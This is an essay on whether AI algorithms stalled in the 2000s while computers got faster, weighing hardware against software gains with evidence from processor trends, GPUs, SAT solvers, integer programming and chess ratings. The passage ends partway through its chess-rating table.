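# Did AI Software Stall in the 2000s While Computers Got Faster?

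## What was said to have stalled, and how are software and hardware gains told apart?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do things people use their intelligence for, such as following speech, translating a letter or playing chess. An AI system can improve by running on a faster computer or by using a better algorithm, the step-by-step method that a program follows. Between about 2000 and 2011, computer scientists, entrepreneurs and government advisers disagreed about whether AI algorithms had become much better, though computers had clearly become much faster.

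Hardware progress means machines that do more computation per second or per dollar. Algorithmic progress means methods that get better results from the same machine and data, or the same results from less computation. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a program. Moore's law is often used as shorthand for hardware progress, but it is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and it doesn't describe speed. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems that researchers can use to compare programs from different years.

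### The dispute, 2000 to 2011

In 2000 the website Edge published *One Half a Manifesto*, in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier attacked the faith that exponentially faster chips would take care of everything else. Lanier described a "reverse Moore's Law", in which software grew larger and slower until it used up whatever the new chips offered. He granted that speech recognition and translation had improved, but argued that the core techniques of software "simply haven't kept up with hardware". His example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop for quick searching. The indexing took an hour around 1990 but ran overnight ten years later, on a far faster laptop.

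Part of Lanier's explanation weakens the example. Disks had filled up, and for many algorithms a problem twice as large takes much more than twice as long. If the running time grows with the square of the number of files, a machine 100 times faster can handle only ten times as many files in the same hour. With more files than that, the user waits longer even though neither the chip nor the algorithm has got worse. Lanier also blamed old code that programmers were afraid to replace, and disks whose capacity had grown faster than the speed of their connections to the rest of the machine. These problems explain well why users felt they had gained little from faster chips, but they are little evidence of whether anyone had found better algorithms.

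The inventor Ray Kurzweil, replying in *One Half an Argument*, put the delays down to users who kept demanding more functions, and invited Lanier to try getting work done on a fifteen-year-old computer. Kurzweil's reply on Edge also has a price comparison. In 1985, $5,000 bought a speech recogniser with a 1,000-word vocabulary that needed three hours of training and could not handle continuous speech. By 2001, $50 bought one with 100,000 words that took continuous speech after five minutes. That is strong evidence of progress and almost none about its source, since the newer package ran on a newer machine. Kurzweil conceded, moreover, that software moved more slowly. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, and the computing power that a dollar buys about every year. Over twelve years those rates give a factor of 4 against a factor of about 4,000. (Productivity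 here means how much software a team can write, which is a different matter from how good its algorithms are.)

By 2010 people were making the complaint about AI in particular. In May commenters at Econlib (2010) were arguing over the writer Robert Fortner's description of speech recognition as a "flat line since 2001". In December the US President's science advisers took nearly the opposite view, writing that algorithms for speech recognition, translation, chess and logistics planning had "evolved remarkably in the past decade". The data-storage blog StorageMojo reprinted the passage the next month. Its only figure was a 43-million-fold speedup on a production-planning problem outside AI, and the advisers credited most of that speedup to algorithms. They gave no number for the AI tasks because those had improved as much in quality as in running time.

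StorageMojo's blogger called this wishful thinking. He argued that a faster chip speeds up every program, while a better algorithm helps only the application it was written for, so piecemeal gains could not replace the general speedups of earlier decades. That may well be right, but it concerns how widely the gains spread and leaves open how large they were in any one field. Edward Lazowska, who co-chaired the advisers' working group, went further than the advisers had. In remarks that appear in the Computing Community Consortium's *Software Progress Beats Moore's Law* (2011), he said that algorithms had made the gains of Moore's law "look trivial". He admitted that progress was harder to measure in non-numerical tasks, but cited language understanding, speech recognition and computer vision as proof that the same was true of those tasks.

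The best-known exchange came in October 2011, when Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves published an article in *MIT Technology Review* against Kurzweil's forecast of a "singularity" around 2045, a point at which machine intelligence would vastly exceed all human intelligence. They wrote that "it isn't enough to just run today's software faster" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2015). Someone would have to write much smarter software. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) lists the three routes they saw to it: understand the brain in detail, copy a brain, or build an equivalent from scratch. All three need scientific discoveries, which arrive irregularly. They also run into what Allen and Greaves called the complexity brake, the tendency of each advance in understanding to uncover further complications. AI Impacts points out that the article contains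 no comparable measures of how fast brain science or AI was moving. Without them, the claim that progress is slow can't be turned into a date.

Kurzweil replied within days. In the opening of his rebuttal, copied in the blog post *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), he lists the idea that "software is stuck in the mud" among the old criticisms he had written his 2005 book to answer.

### Three claims

These writers were often talking past each other, because at least three separate claims were in play.

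The stall claim is that AI's abilities stopped improving. Fortner's flat line is an example, limited to speech. Benchmark scores can test the claim directly, even if we don't know what machine produced them.

The hardware-only claim is that abilities did improve, but only because old methods ran on faster computers. People have made this claim in praise as well as in complaint. By Wladawsky-Berger's account, Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee's 2011 book *Race Against the Machine* attributed IBM's quiz program Watson, Apple's assistant Siri and Google's driverless cars to Moore's law and exponential growth. Scores alone cannot test the hardware-only claim. It is more useful to ask, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked his blog readers in 2011, whether something like Watson could have been built in 2000.

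The milder claim is that software lagged, meaning that algorithms improved but more slowly than hardware. Lanier's remark about core techniques comes closest to this claim, and the two doubling times given by Kurzweil, who argued the other side, amount to a version of it. Software can lag and still improve a great deal. A method whose efficiency doubles every three years gains a factor of ten in a decade, while chips that double in speed every eighteen months gain a factor of 100.

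Evidence for one of these claims can count against another. If speech recognition was flat for a decade while computers got faster, then faster computers were not improving it either, and the hardware-only claim is wrong for speech.

### Splitting a speedup in two

For problems that a program either solves or does not, the accounting looks simple. Lipton (2011), in *Big Problems With Big Iron*, a blog post about a troubled supercomputer project, gives the formula:

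total speedup = hardware speedup × algorithm speedup

In an invented example, an old program on an old machine takes 1,000 minutes to draw up an airline's schedule. The same program takes 10 minutes on a new machine, so the hardware speedup is 100. A new program on the new machine takes half a minute, so the software speedup is 20. The total speedup is 100 × 20 = 2,000. Because the factors multiply, it makes sense to compare them in doublings. The hardware speedup is about 6.6 doublings and the software speedup is about 4.3, so hardware supplied roughly 60 percent of the gain.

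The remaining combination is the new program on the old machine. If it takes 50 minutes there, it is again 20 times faster than the old program, so the software gain is the same on both machines. A time-leap test is an experiment that runs old software on new machines and new software on old ones. A reader named Gasarch left an informal version under Lipton's post. A numerical analyst had once told him that he would rather have the algorithms of 2000 on a computer of 1950 than the algorithms of 1950 on a computer of 2000. This is a preference, not a measurement, and it does not account for memory, since many programs of 2000 would not have fitted into a computer of 1950.

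Suppose, then, that a new method keeps large tables in memory. On the old machine the tables do not fit, the program spends its time fetching them from disk, and the whole advantage disappears. The four running times might be these:

| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | 1,000 minutes | 100 minutes |
| New program | 1,000 minutes | 2 minutes |

The total speedup is 500. Upgrading the machine first gives a factor of 10 from the hardware and then 50 from the algorithm. If the new program is installed first, it gives no speedup, and the hardware then gives the full 500. Both calculations are correct, but they support opposite conclusions about whether hardware or software contributed more. The geometric mean of the two gives the hardware about 71 and the algorithm about 7, but using it is only a convention. The factor of 50 comes from using the new program and the new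 machine together. Giving the running times for all four combinations of program and machine is more honest than giving either split.

The mild form of this effect is a scale-dependent improvement, a better method whose advantage grows with the amount of compute used. The most important case for AI is the neural network, a program whose many numerical weights come from training on examples. Backpropagation is the standard method for computing how each weight should change to reduce the network's error. Researchers later trained neural networks on GPUs, graphics chips that do many simple calculations at once. If backpropagation does little on a slow computer and a lot on a fast one, the split of credit between the method and the hardware depends on which change is counted first.

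### The choice of unit

The formula does not directly fit most AI tasks, because a newer program produces a better transcript or plays a stronger game instead of finishing the same job sooner. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Grace (2013) estimated the software's part by subtracting the approximate contribution of hardware from overall progress. This is equivalent to division if the scale is logarithmic, so that equal steps stand for equal multiplications. By this method, gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware. Grace advised reading many of the underlying figures as optimistic, since people tend to report on problems where progress has been fast. The same caution applies to the planning problem cited by the President's advisers.

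The result also depends on the measure used. When a chess program's speed doubles, it examines twice as many positions in the same time but looks only slightly further ahead. Each doubling adds roughly the same number of points to its Elo rating. (Elo is a scale of playing strength on which the difference between two ratings predicts the expected score. A player rated 200 points higher should score about 75%.) Repeated doublings therefore produce exponential growth in positions examined but steady growth in Elo.

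Speech recognition is usually measured by word error rate, the number of words substituted, omitted or inserted in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. If a recogniser's error rate falls from 40 percent to 20, 10 and then 5 at equal intervals, the gains in percentage points are 20, 10 and 5, and progress seems to be slowing. On a logarithmic scale, the same results form a straight line because the error rate halves each time. Grace noted the same ambiguity in machine translation, where progress in percentage accuracy appeared to have slowed. However, one more percentage point arguably adds much more to a translation's usefulness near 90 percent accuracy than near 30 percent.

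A constant error rate is flat on every scale, so arguments about units do little to weaken the claim that progress stalled, though they can undermine the claim that it slowed. The claim that software lagged behind hardware also requires a unit that applies to both. The obvious candidate is compute, measured by how much faster a machine the old method would need to match the new one. If a new chess program is 140 Elo points stronger on the same computer, and each doubling of speed adds 70 points, the improvement is equivalent to two doublings, or a machine four times as fast.

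People can fit different curves to the same data even when they agree on the unit. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fits an S-shaped curve to estimates from the evaluation group METR of how long a task AI models can complete half the time. Growth on that curve is fastest in June 2025. The early part of an S-curve looks much like an exponential, so the data available in February 2026 could not show which curve was right. The paper acknowledges that it is unclear whether progress will level off.

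### Why the answer mattered

Much of the interest came from a forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he argued that AI improves as quickly as researchers get faster hardware, and he expected cheap machines to match the brain in the 2020s. In *Power and Presence* (1998), he compared the retina with computer vision programs that detect edges and motion, and estimated that it does the equivalent of 1 billion instructions per second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, which gives 100 trillion instructions per second.

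In Hanson and Moravec (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked Moravec whether the pace of AI progress was set by the typical researcher's computer or by the largest computer any AI researcher could use. If it was the typical researcher's computer, giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest would greatly speed up AI. A correlation between chips and abilities does not distinguish between these possibilities or show that better chips caused the gains.

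*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) sets out the general form of the forecast: computing power beyond the human brain's will become cheap within a few decades, someone will probably develop the software for human-level AI within two decades after that, and so human-level AI will probably exist before 2060. According to Sandberg's summary of their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), critics such as Lanier usually attack the step from cheap hardware to software. Shulman and Sandberg found a real but weak link between hardware and AI performance in many fields, and better software often seemed to bring larger jumps. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an "equally radical intelligence improvement".

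That last comparison is shaky because it needs a unit of intelligence. A billionfold increase is about thirty doublings. If each doubling adds a constant step, as in chess, we should expect thirty steps, and whether they look radical depends on the scale. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Thorstad later disagreed on the same point. According to a summary of Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, Bostrom suggested that the intelligence of artificial agents had been doubling every eighteen months, while Thorstad saw fifty years of diminishing returns from better hardware.

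Shulman and Sandberg attributed the weak link to AI's dependence on rare insights and on experiments that researchers must do one after another. Ten thousand people working for one year probably cannot do what a thousand can do in ten. The two found a slow, unpredictable wait for software worrying because of what happens to hardware in the meantime. If the software comes early, the first human-level AI will need nearly all the computing power its builders can afford, and its further growth will have to wait for more hardware. If the software comes late, hardware will have improved. Suppose the necessary machine costs $1 billion at first and prices halve every two years. After twenty years, the same money buys about a thousand such machines, so the builders can run a thousand copies of the AI at once. Sandberg called this surplus a hardware overhang.

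The argument assumes that human-level AI can speed up its own improvement, which was contested then and still is. If it can, pessimism about software implies a later and more abrupt transition, with little warning and strong incentives to cut corners on safety. Anna Salamon (2011), of the Singularity Institute, reached a similar conclusion and added that most AI researchers of the time suspected that software was the bottleneck. Sandberg considered several remedies, including deliberately slowing Moore's law, but doubted that anyone would want to do that.

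## How much faster did computers get, and did AI researchers use the speed?

Computers kept getting faster, as both sides of the dispute assumed, but how much faster depends on the measure. Between 2000 and 2011, the number of transistors on a chip grew at its old pace, while clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second, stopped rising partway through. A program that nobody rewrote gained much less speed than Moore's law might suggest.

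### What grew and what stopped

*CPU DB* (Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, 2012) collected data on 790 processors from 17 manufacturers. In the 25 years after Intel released its 80386 chip, the number of transistors on a processor grew 16,000-fold. On average, it doubled every 21 or 22 months, which is nearly 50-fold growth in a decade.

Clock speeds rose from about 1 gigahertz (a billion steps per second) in 2000 to about 3 in 2002, then stayed there. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) lists a Pentium 4 of February 2004 at 3.2 gigahertz and a Core i3 of July 2010 at slightly less. The newer chip still scored three times as high on SPEC, an industry set of benchmark programs, because it did more work in each step. These scores measure single-thread performance, the speed at which a processor runs one sequence of instructions. By this measure, processors became 28 times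 faster between 1996 and 2004, or about 52 percent a year, but only 4.6 times faster over the next eight years, or 21 percent a year.

The US National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) reports a sharper slowdown. According to its summary, single-processor performance grew 100-fold per decade before 2004 but only about twofold per decade afterwards, which left chips in 2010 about ten times slower than they would have been on the old trend. Most of the disagreement with the SPEC growth rates arises because the Council's chart plots clock rate. The shortfall in 2010 was closer to a factor of 4 by the SPEC rates.

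SPEC, the standard measure of hardware progress, is the better guide to how long a user waits. It probably overstates hardware gains a little, because software improvements also raise its scores. Danowitz and colleagues found that better compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, had raised scores on one SPEC program 18-fold on unchanged chips. Many "single-core" results also came from tests with automatic parallelisation switched on.

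Growth in the performance that a dollar bought in an ordinary processor also slowed. It was about 48 percent a year from 1994 to 2004, 29 percent a year from 2004 to 2008, and 8 percent a year from 2008 to 2013. At those rates, a dollar bought about 15 times as much performance in 2010 as in 2000. If performance per dollar had doubled every year, as Kurzweil estimated, it would have bought about 1,000 times as much.

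### Why clock speeds levelled off

For decades, manufacturers could make chips faster without making them hotter by following scaling rules that the engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues published in 1974. The National Research Council describes what happens when engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor of 1.4 (roughly the square root of 2) and lower its voltage by the same factor. Each transistor then takes up half the area, so twice as many fit on the chip. Each also switches 1.4 times as fast, so the clock can speed up by the same factor.

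The energy used in one switch is proportional to the capacitance, which is the charge the circuit holds per volt, multiplied by the square of the voltage. Capacitance falls by a factor of 1.4 and the squared voltage by a factor of 2, so the energy falls by a factor of 2.8. The heat from each square millimetre therefore changes by

2 (transistors) × 1.4 (clock speed) ÷ 2.8 (energy per switch) = 1

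The new chip does 2.8 times as much switching and gets no hotter. This is Dennard scaling.

Well before the rule failed, designers were raising clock speeds faster than the transistors themselves were speeding up. They did this by dividing each instruction into more and shorter stages, as on an assembly line. The 80386 had two stages, and a late Pentium 4 had more than thirty. Danowitz and colleagues estimate that without such changes, the processors of 2012 would have run at only about 500 megahertz. The changes also produced more heat, and power per unit of chip area rose more than 32-fold between the 80386 and 2005. Air cooling can handle about 130 watts per chip, and fast processors were getting close to that by the early 2000s.

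Then the supply voltage stopped falling. A transistor is a switch that blocks current with an energy barrier, whose height is called the threshold voltage. Some electrons always have enough thermal energy to cross the barrier, and lowering the threshold by 100 millivolts lets through about ten times as much current. This leakage was too small to matter when thresholds were around 800 millivolts, but lowering them to 300 would multiply it by 100,000. Once leakage began to add noticeably to a chip's total power, engineers largely stopped lowering thresholds. They couldn't lower the supply voltage much either, because a transistor switches slowly when its supply voltage is only just above its threshold.

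With the voltage fixed, shrinking a transistor cuts the energy per switch by a factor of only 1.4. Twice as many transistors running 1.4 times as fast now produce twice the heat, which a chip already at its cooling limit can't get rid of. The chip can run only half of its transistors at the higher speed, but then each generation brings a gain of 1.4 times instead of the earlier 2.8.

### Several cores instead of one fast one

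The number of transistors manufacturers could put on a chip still doubled about every two years. But according to an Intel rule of thumb called Pollack's rule, doubling the transistors in a single processor made it only about 50 percent faster. Power use also rose faster than performance. With improvements in manufacturing factored out, the power used by Intel's designs grew in proportion to performance raised to the exponent 1.73. The Pentium 4 was about six times as fast as the older i486 would have been in the same technology, but it used 23 times the power.

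Read in the other direction, the same relationship favours several slower processors, or cores, on one chip. A core that runs at 67 percent of full speed needs 0.67^1.73, or about half, of the power. Two of them use as much power as one fast core and together do 1.34 times the work, provided there is work for both. A program that consists of a single sequence of instructions can use only one of them, and it runs a third slower than before. (In practice manufacturers went on improving individual cores, which is where the 21 percent a year came from.)

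Most software of the time was serial. The National Research Council found that programmers had learned to keep two or even four cores busy with separate jobs, but mostly had not divided single jobs among them. Until about 2004, an old program ran faster on each new machine without changes. After that, programmers had to rewrite it to get most of the benefit. This makes the hardware-only claim harder to support for the later 2000s, because the speed of an old program on one core of a new desktop was increasing by only about 21 percent a year.

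### Graphics chips become general-purpose

An ordinary processor, or CPU, devotes many of its transistors to finishing one sequence of instructions quickly, for instance by guessing which way a program will branch. A GPU can use more of them for arithmetic, because the pixels of a picture can be computed separately and in any order. *A Survey of General-Purpose Computation on Graphics Hardware* (Owens, Luebke and colleagues, 2007) reports that a graphics card costing about $380 in 2006 could sustain 240 billion arithmetic operations per second. The theoretical maximum of a fast dual-core Pentium was 25.6 billion. GPUs were also improving faster, by a factor of 1.7 to 2.3 a year on graphics measures, compared with about 1.4 for CPUs.

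This speed was awkward to use. Early GPUs performed a fixed list of drawing operations. Manufacturers replaced some of these with stages that users could program, and from 2002 the programs could work with floating-point numbers, which scientific calculation needs. But programmers still had to set up every calculation as if they were drawing a picture. To simulate a fluid, for example, they drew a rectangle with a pixel for each point of the fluid and wrote a "shading" program to calculate each point's next state from its neighbours. The chip stored the result as an image, which became the input for the next round. A shading program could not choose where in memory to write its result, and the chips of 2006 had no proper integers.

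In 2007 the chip maker Nvidia released CUDA, which let programmers write for its GPUs in a version of the C language without having to present their calculations as drawing. Research languages such as Brook had already hidden some of the graphics, and AMD had opened up its own chips at a lower level. CUDA also let programs write anywhere in the card's memory. *GPU Computing* (Owens, Houston and colleagues, 2008) describes a test on a basic operation, computing the running totals of a list. The CUDA version was up to 20 times as fast as a CPU. Better access to the chip also made it up to seven times as fast as a version written for the same card in the older graphics style.

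Researchers soon reported that GPUs beat CPUs by factors of 10 to 1,000. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth*, using 14 calculations that suit parallel machines and carefully tuned programs for both an Nvidia GTX280 GPU and a four-core Intel Core i7 CPU. The GPU was 2.5 times as fast on average. It was slower at sorting, and 14.9 times as fast at detecting collisions between objects, where special graphics circuits helped. They found that many of the larger claims came from comparing tuned GPU programs with untuned CPU programs, so some of the reported speedup was due to the tuning rather than the chip.

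Intel employees wrote the study, and Intel had an interest in the answer. In a blog post, *Debunking Intel's Attempt to Debunk the GPU Performance Myth*, mrb objected that the GPU dated from June 2008 and was two generations old. The objection is fair, but even if GPUs had doubled in speed in each of the next two years, their average advantage would have been a factor of 10, not 100. The test also favoured the GPU by leaving out the time it takes to move data to and from the graphics card. A Georgia Tech paper, "On the Limits of GPU Acceleration", also raised doubts, and HPCwire's *GPU Computing II* (2010) discussed it alongside the Intel study.

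The most relevant of the 14 calculations for AI is multiplying large matrices, which makes up much of the work of training a neural network. The GPU did this at 364 billion operations per second and the CPU at 94 billion, so the GPU was 3.9 times as fast.

### What a decade of hardware was worth to one program

These figures give a rough estimate of the speedup from replacing a desktop computer of 2000 with a similarly priced one of 2010. Four years of 52 percent annual improvement and six of 21 percent make a serial program about 17 times as fast. A program that divides perfectly among four cores could run 4 × 17 = 68 times as fast. A GPU 2.5 times as fast as the four cores together would raise the gain to 170, or to about 265 for matrix multiplication.

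Few programs can run entirely in parallel. If a fraction p of the work can run in parallel on hardware n times as fast as one core, and the rest must run on a single core, then by Amdahl's law the whole program speeds up by 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n). Here n is 4 for the four cores and 10 for the GPU.

| Share of work that can run in parallel | One core | Four cores | With a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 17 | 17 |
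| 50% | 17 | 27 | 31 |
| 90% | 17 | 52 | 89 |
| All | 17 | 68 | 170 |

The hardware gain of the decade was from 4 to more than 7 doublings, depending on the program. The top row shows the speedup that an unchanged program from 2000 would have received. Gains above 17-fold required new code, and often a different algorithm, so calling them pure hardware gains overstates the hardware's contribution. The GPU column is also uncertain because it is based on one pair of chips and an average over 14 very different calculations.

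### Did AI researchers use the extra speed?

The best long record of the compute used in AI is *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), by Sevilla, Heim and colleagues. They gathered 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022. Each system had to learn from data, come with experimental results, improve on earlier work and be notable in some way, such as having more than 1,000 citations. Where a paper did not report its training compute, they estimated it from the number of operations in one pass through the model or from how long the machines had run. They expected most estimates to be right to within a factor of about two. The figures cover only the final training run, not the trial runs before it.

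Training compute doubled roughly every 21 months until about 2010, and every six months or slightly less after that. Over ten years, the first rate gives a 50-fold increase and the second more than a millionfold. The earlier rate is close to Moore's law, which is what we would expect if researchers spent about the same amount of money on each generation of machines. The later rate far exceeded the improvement in chips, so researchers must also have used more machines, run them for longer or chosen chips better suited to the work. A few researchers had trained neural networks on GPUs by 2006, before CUDA.

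The record provides little evidence about the 2000s in particular. The trend up to 2009 is based on 19 systems, about one for every three years. The 95 percent range for the doubling time is 17 to 29 months, which means a 17-fold to 130-fold increase in a decade. That range covers nearly the whole span of the table above, from an unchanged serial program to one that makes good use of a GPU. If AI researchers had fallen behind the hardware for five years, a trend line fitted to so few points would hardly show it. An earlier estimate, which Sevilla and colleagues cite, put the doubling time before 2012 at about two years, but it added only ten papers from that period.

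The list also leaves out chess programs and logistics planners that did not learn from data, though they made up a good part of the AI that people were arguing about. It leaves out most commercial systems too, whose owners seldom published such details. And because it consists of milestones, it is a poor guide to the computers on ordinary researchers' desks, which were the subject of one of the two possibilities Hanson had raised with Moravec.

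## Where software can be timed against hardware, did it keep up?

In a few fields, researchers can compare programs from different years on the same machine. Logical satisfiability, integer programming and chess have good records of such comparisons. All three are AI or close to it, and the President's advisers had named both chess and logistics planning. An unchanged serial program ran about 17 times as fast on a new desktop in 2010 as on a new one in 2000, and this is the hardware gain to compare with the software gains.

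### Logical satisfiability

A satisfiability (SAT) problem is a list of conditions on variables that can each be true or false. A program called a solver must find values that meet every condition or prove that none exist. Engineers use solvers to look for errors in chip designs, among other things. With 300 variables there are about 10^90 combinations, so a solver can't try them one by one.

The main method of the early 1990s was to guess a value for one variable, work out which other values that forced, and guess again. When the solver reached a contradiction, it undid its latest guess and tried the opposite value, but kept no record of why the guess had failed. Suppose that A and D cannot both be true, but it takes a long chain of deductions to show this. If the solver guesses A, then values for twenty irrelevant variables, then D, it may run into the same contradiction for every combination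 of those twenty values, up to about a million times.

Clause learning, which took over in the late 1990s, removes the repetition. The solver traces the contradiction back to the guesses that caused it and adds a new condition, "not both A and D", to the list. It can also jump straight back to the relevant guess. Solvers gained better data structures and rules for choosing the next variable at about the same time.

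Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran a full time-leap test on these programs. They borrowed old computers from friends and colleagues and got old source code from other researchers' disks and mailboxes. (The source code of one solver, siege, seems to be lost, so they ran a surviving executable.) The old machine was a 467-megahertz Pentium III from 1999, and the new one was a server bought in 2019 with a 3-gigahertz Xeon processor. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems. The numbers solved were:

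| Solver | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| MiniSat (2008) | 84 | 178 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCal (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

Fichte and colleagues compared the three newest solvers on the old machine with the three oldest on the new one. Neither group included MiniSat. The best new solver solved 106 problems, and the best old solver solved 93. The new solvers averaged 94 and the old ones 80. Each group had 124 problems that at least one of its solvers finished. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware, which seems fair for this set of problems.

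The best of the old solvers solved 73 problems on the old machine. Using a new machine alone raised the best score by 20, a new solver alone by 33, and both together by 122, so more than half of the improvement needed both. This may be partly because developers write solvers for the machines they have. MapleSat19 won the 2019 competition, but on the Pentium III it solved only four more problems than Grasp. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it closely to modern hardware.

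Grasp solved only three more problems on chips twenty years newer. A faster machine adds only problems that the solver was already fairly close to finishing. If a problem would take a thousand years, a machine 100 times as fast cuts that to ten years, and the solver still runs out of time. The count of solved problems is therefore a rough measure of hardware's contribution, because it can miss a large speedup.

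One comparison in the same experiment favours hardware. The computer scientist Donald Knuth has written solvers of several generations in a uniform style, without optimising them for particular chips. His solver without clause learning solved 45 problems on the new machine, with another program simplifying each problem first, while his clause-learning solver solved 31 on the old machine. The result of a time-leap test evidently depends on whose programs represent each period.

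The MiniSat row shows a large gain in the 2000s. On the 2019 machine, siege solved 93 problems and MiniSat, five years newer, solved 178. The next eleven years added 17 more. The timing of these gains is less certain than it looks, because the problems came from competitions held in 2009 and 2012 and probably suit solvers of about that age. With only 200 problems, later solvers also had little room to improve.

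The SAT competitions provide a better measure, since they recorded running times. Grace compared the best times on 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in two consecutive competitions between 2007 and 2011. On average, the time fell by 35 percent in two years, or 19 percent a year. The hardware was identical in 2007 and 2009 and only slightly different in 2011. A 19 percent cut in time makes a solver about 24 percent faster, and single-thread processor performance was growing by about 21 percent a year then. So SAT algorithms kept up with single processor cores, though the cores were by then improving much more slowly than they once had.

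Progress was also uneven. Solving times fell by 13 percent a year between 2007 and 2009 and by 36 percent a year over the next two years. Times fell by 24 percent a year for problems that had initially taken more than 100 seconds and by 9 percent a year for those that had taken less than one second.

### Linear and integer programming

Linear programming means finding the cheapest or most profitable plan when costs and limits are all proportional to the quantities involved. A factory might use it to decide how much of each product to make with a given supply of steel and labour. Bixby's *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* traces the modern subject to George Dantzig's work in 1947.

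Many real plans also need whole numbers, since an airline cannot buy half an aircraft. Mixed-integer programming allows for this but is much harder than linear programming. A typical solver first ignores the whole-number rule and solves the easier linear problem. If the answer is 2.5 aircraft, the solver splits the problem into one case with at most two and another with at least three. It repeats this within each case and discards any case whose best possible result is worse than a plan it has found. It also adds constraints, called cutting planes, that rule out fractional answers but no whole-number ones.

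In 2010, the President's advisers cited a speedup reported by the mathematician Martin Grötschel. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the machines and methods of 1988 took about one minute in 2003. Grötschel credited a factor of about 1,000 to faster machines and 43,000 to better algorithms. These factors match the total speedup, since 82 years is 43.1 million minutes and 1,000 × 43,000 is 43 million. Algorithms contributed 15.4 doublings in speed and machines contributed 10, so algorithms accounted for about 61 percent of the doublings.

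The example has other weaknesses as evidence about the 2000s. The 82-year starting time is an estimate, and most of the fifteen years fall before 2000. The example also covers only one problem, which Grace thought was "very likely chosen to exhibit large speedups".

Robert Bixby, who ran the solver company Gurobi, collected broader evidence. According to Grace's account of a 2010 lecture, he put the gain for a class of linear programming problems in the years up to 2004 at 3,300-fold from algorithms and 1,600-fold from machines. The split is nearly even, and the algorithmic gain is a thirteenth of Grötschel's figure. Algorithms improved little after 2004, so complaints in 2010 that software had stalled had some basis for linear programming.

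Solvers for whole-number problems kept getting faster. Bixby tested versions of the solver CPLEX released between 1991 and 2007 on 1,852 real problems, apparently all on the same hardware, and speed roughly doubled every year. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a later estimate of a 780,000-fold speedup from 1991 to 2015 with hardware factored out, a doubling about every 15 months. It attributes the gain to cutting planes, better ways of splitting problems into cases, preprocessing, search heuristics and faster linear programming. The ellipsoid method has a theoretical guarantee of efficiency, but *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) notes that nobody managed to make it perform well in practice. The great practical gains came from a version of Dantzig's simplex method, which lacks that guarantee.

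*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) points out that Bixby designed the benchmark while running a company that sells solvers, so he had a reason to show large gains. It also identifies a bias that would make the gains look smaller. The tests stopped any program that ran too long, and old solvers probably hit that limit more often, which made them look faster than they were.

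Koch, Berthold and colleagues, a group of academic and industrial researchers, report much smaller numbers in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022). They found that hardware became about 20 times faster for these tasks, while algorithms became about 9 times faster for linear problems and 50 times faster for mixed-integer ones.

| Measurement | Hardware | Algorithms | Algorithms' share, in doublings |
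|---|---|---|---|
| Grötschel's problem, 1988–2003 | 1,000 | 43,000 | 61% |
| Linear, up to 2004 (Bixby) | 1,600 | 3,300 | 52% |
| Linear, 2001–2020 (Koch and colleagues) | 20 | 9 | 42% |
| Mixed-integer, 2001–2020 (Koch and colleagues) | 20 | 50 | 57% |

At the pace of the 780,000-fold estimate, mixed-integer algorithms would have gained a factor of about 46,000 over those nineteen years, not 50. Some of this gap comes from problems that the old solvers never finished. Koch and colleagues warn that their averages considerably underestimate algorithmic progress because these problems have no old running time to compare against. They also found very large differences between individual problems. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports total speedups of between a thousand and a million since the early 2000s. If hardware supplied a factor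 of 20, algorithms supplied a factor of between 50 and 50,000, which exceeds the hardware gain even at the low end.

### Chess

In 2014 Albert Silver, an editor at the chess publisher ChessBase, heard two strong players, one of them a grandmaster, agree that chess programs had not improved in ten years and that their higher ratings came entirely from faster computers. In response, Silver (2014, *Komodo 8*) played the new program Komodo 8 on a smartphone against Deep Shredder 10, a leading program of 2006, on a desktop computer about 50 times as fast. Komodo won four games and drew two. Six games is a small sample, and ChessBase sells Komodo, but if only hardware had improved, Komodo should have lost badly.

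There is much better evidence for the 2000s in the ratings of the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which tested programs against each other on standard machines. Sandin and Haworth (2019), in *The SSDF rating list, 2019-07*, give ratings based on more than 150,000 games. Because the association kept one 1.2-gigahertz Athlon computer in use for years, the programs that led its list at the end of each year can be compared on the same machine:

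| Year | Leading program | Elo rating on the Athlon |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Chess Tiger 14 | 2716 |
| 2002 | Deep Fritz 7 | 2764 |
| 2003 | Shredder 7.04 | 2795 |
| 2004 | Shredder 8 | 2800 |
| 2005 | Shredder 9 | 2812 |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | 2907 |
| 2007 | Rybka 2.3.1 | 2922 |
| 2008 | Deep Rybka 3 | 3071 |

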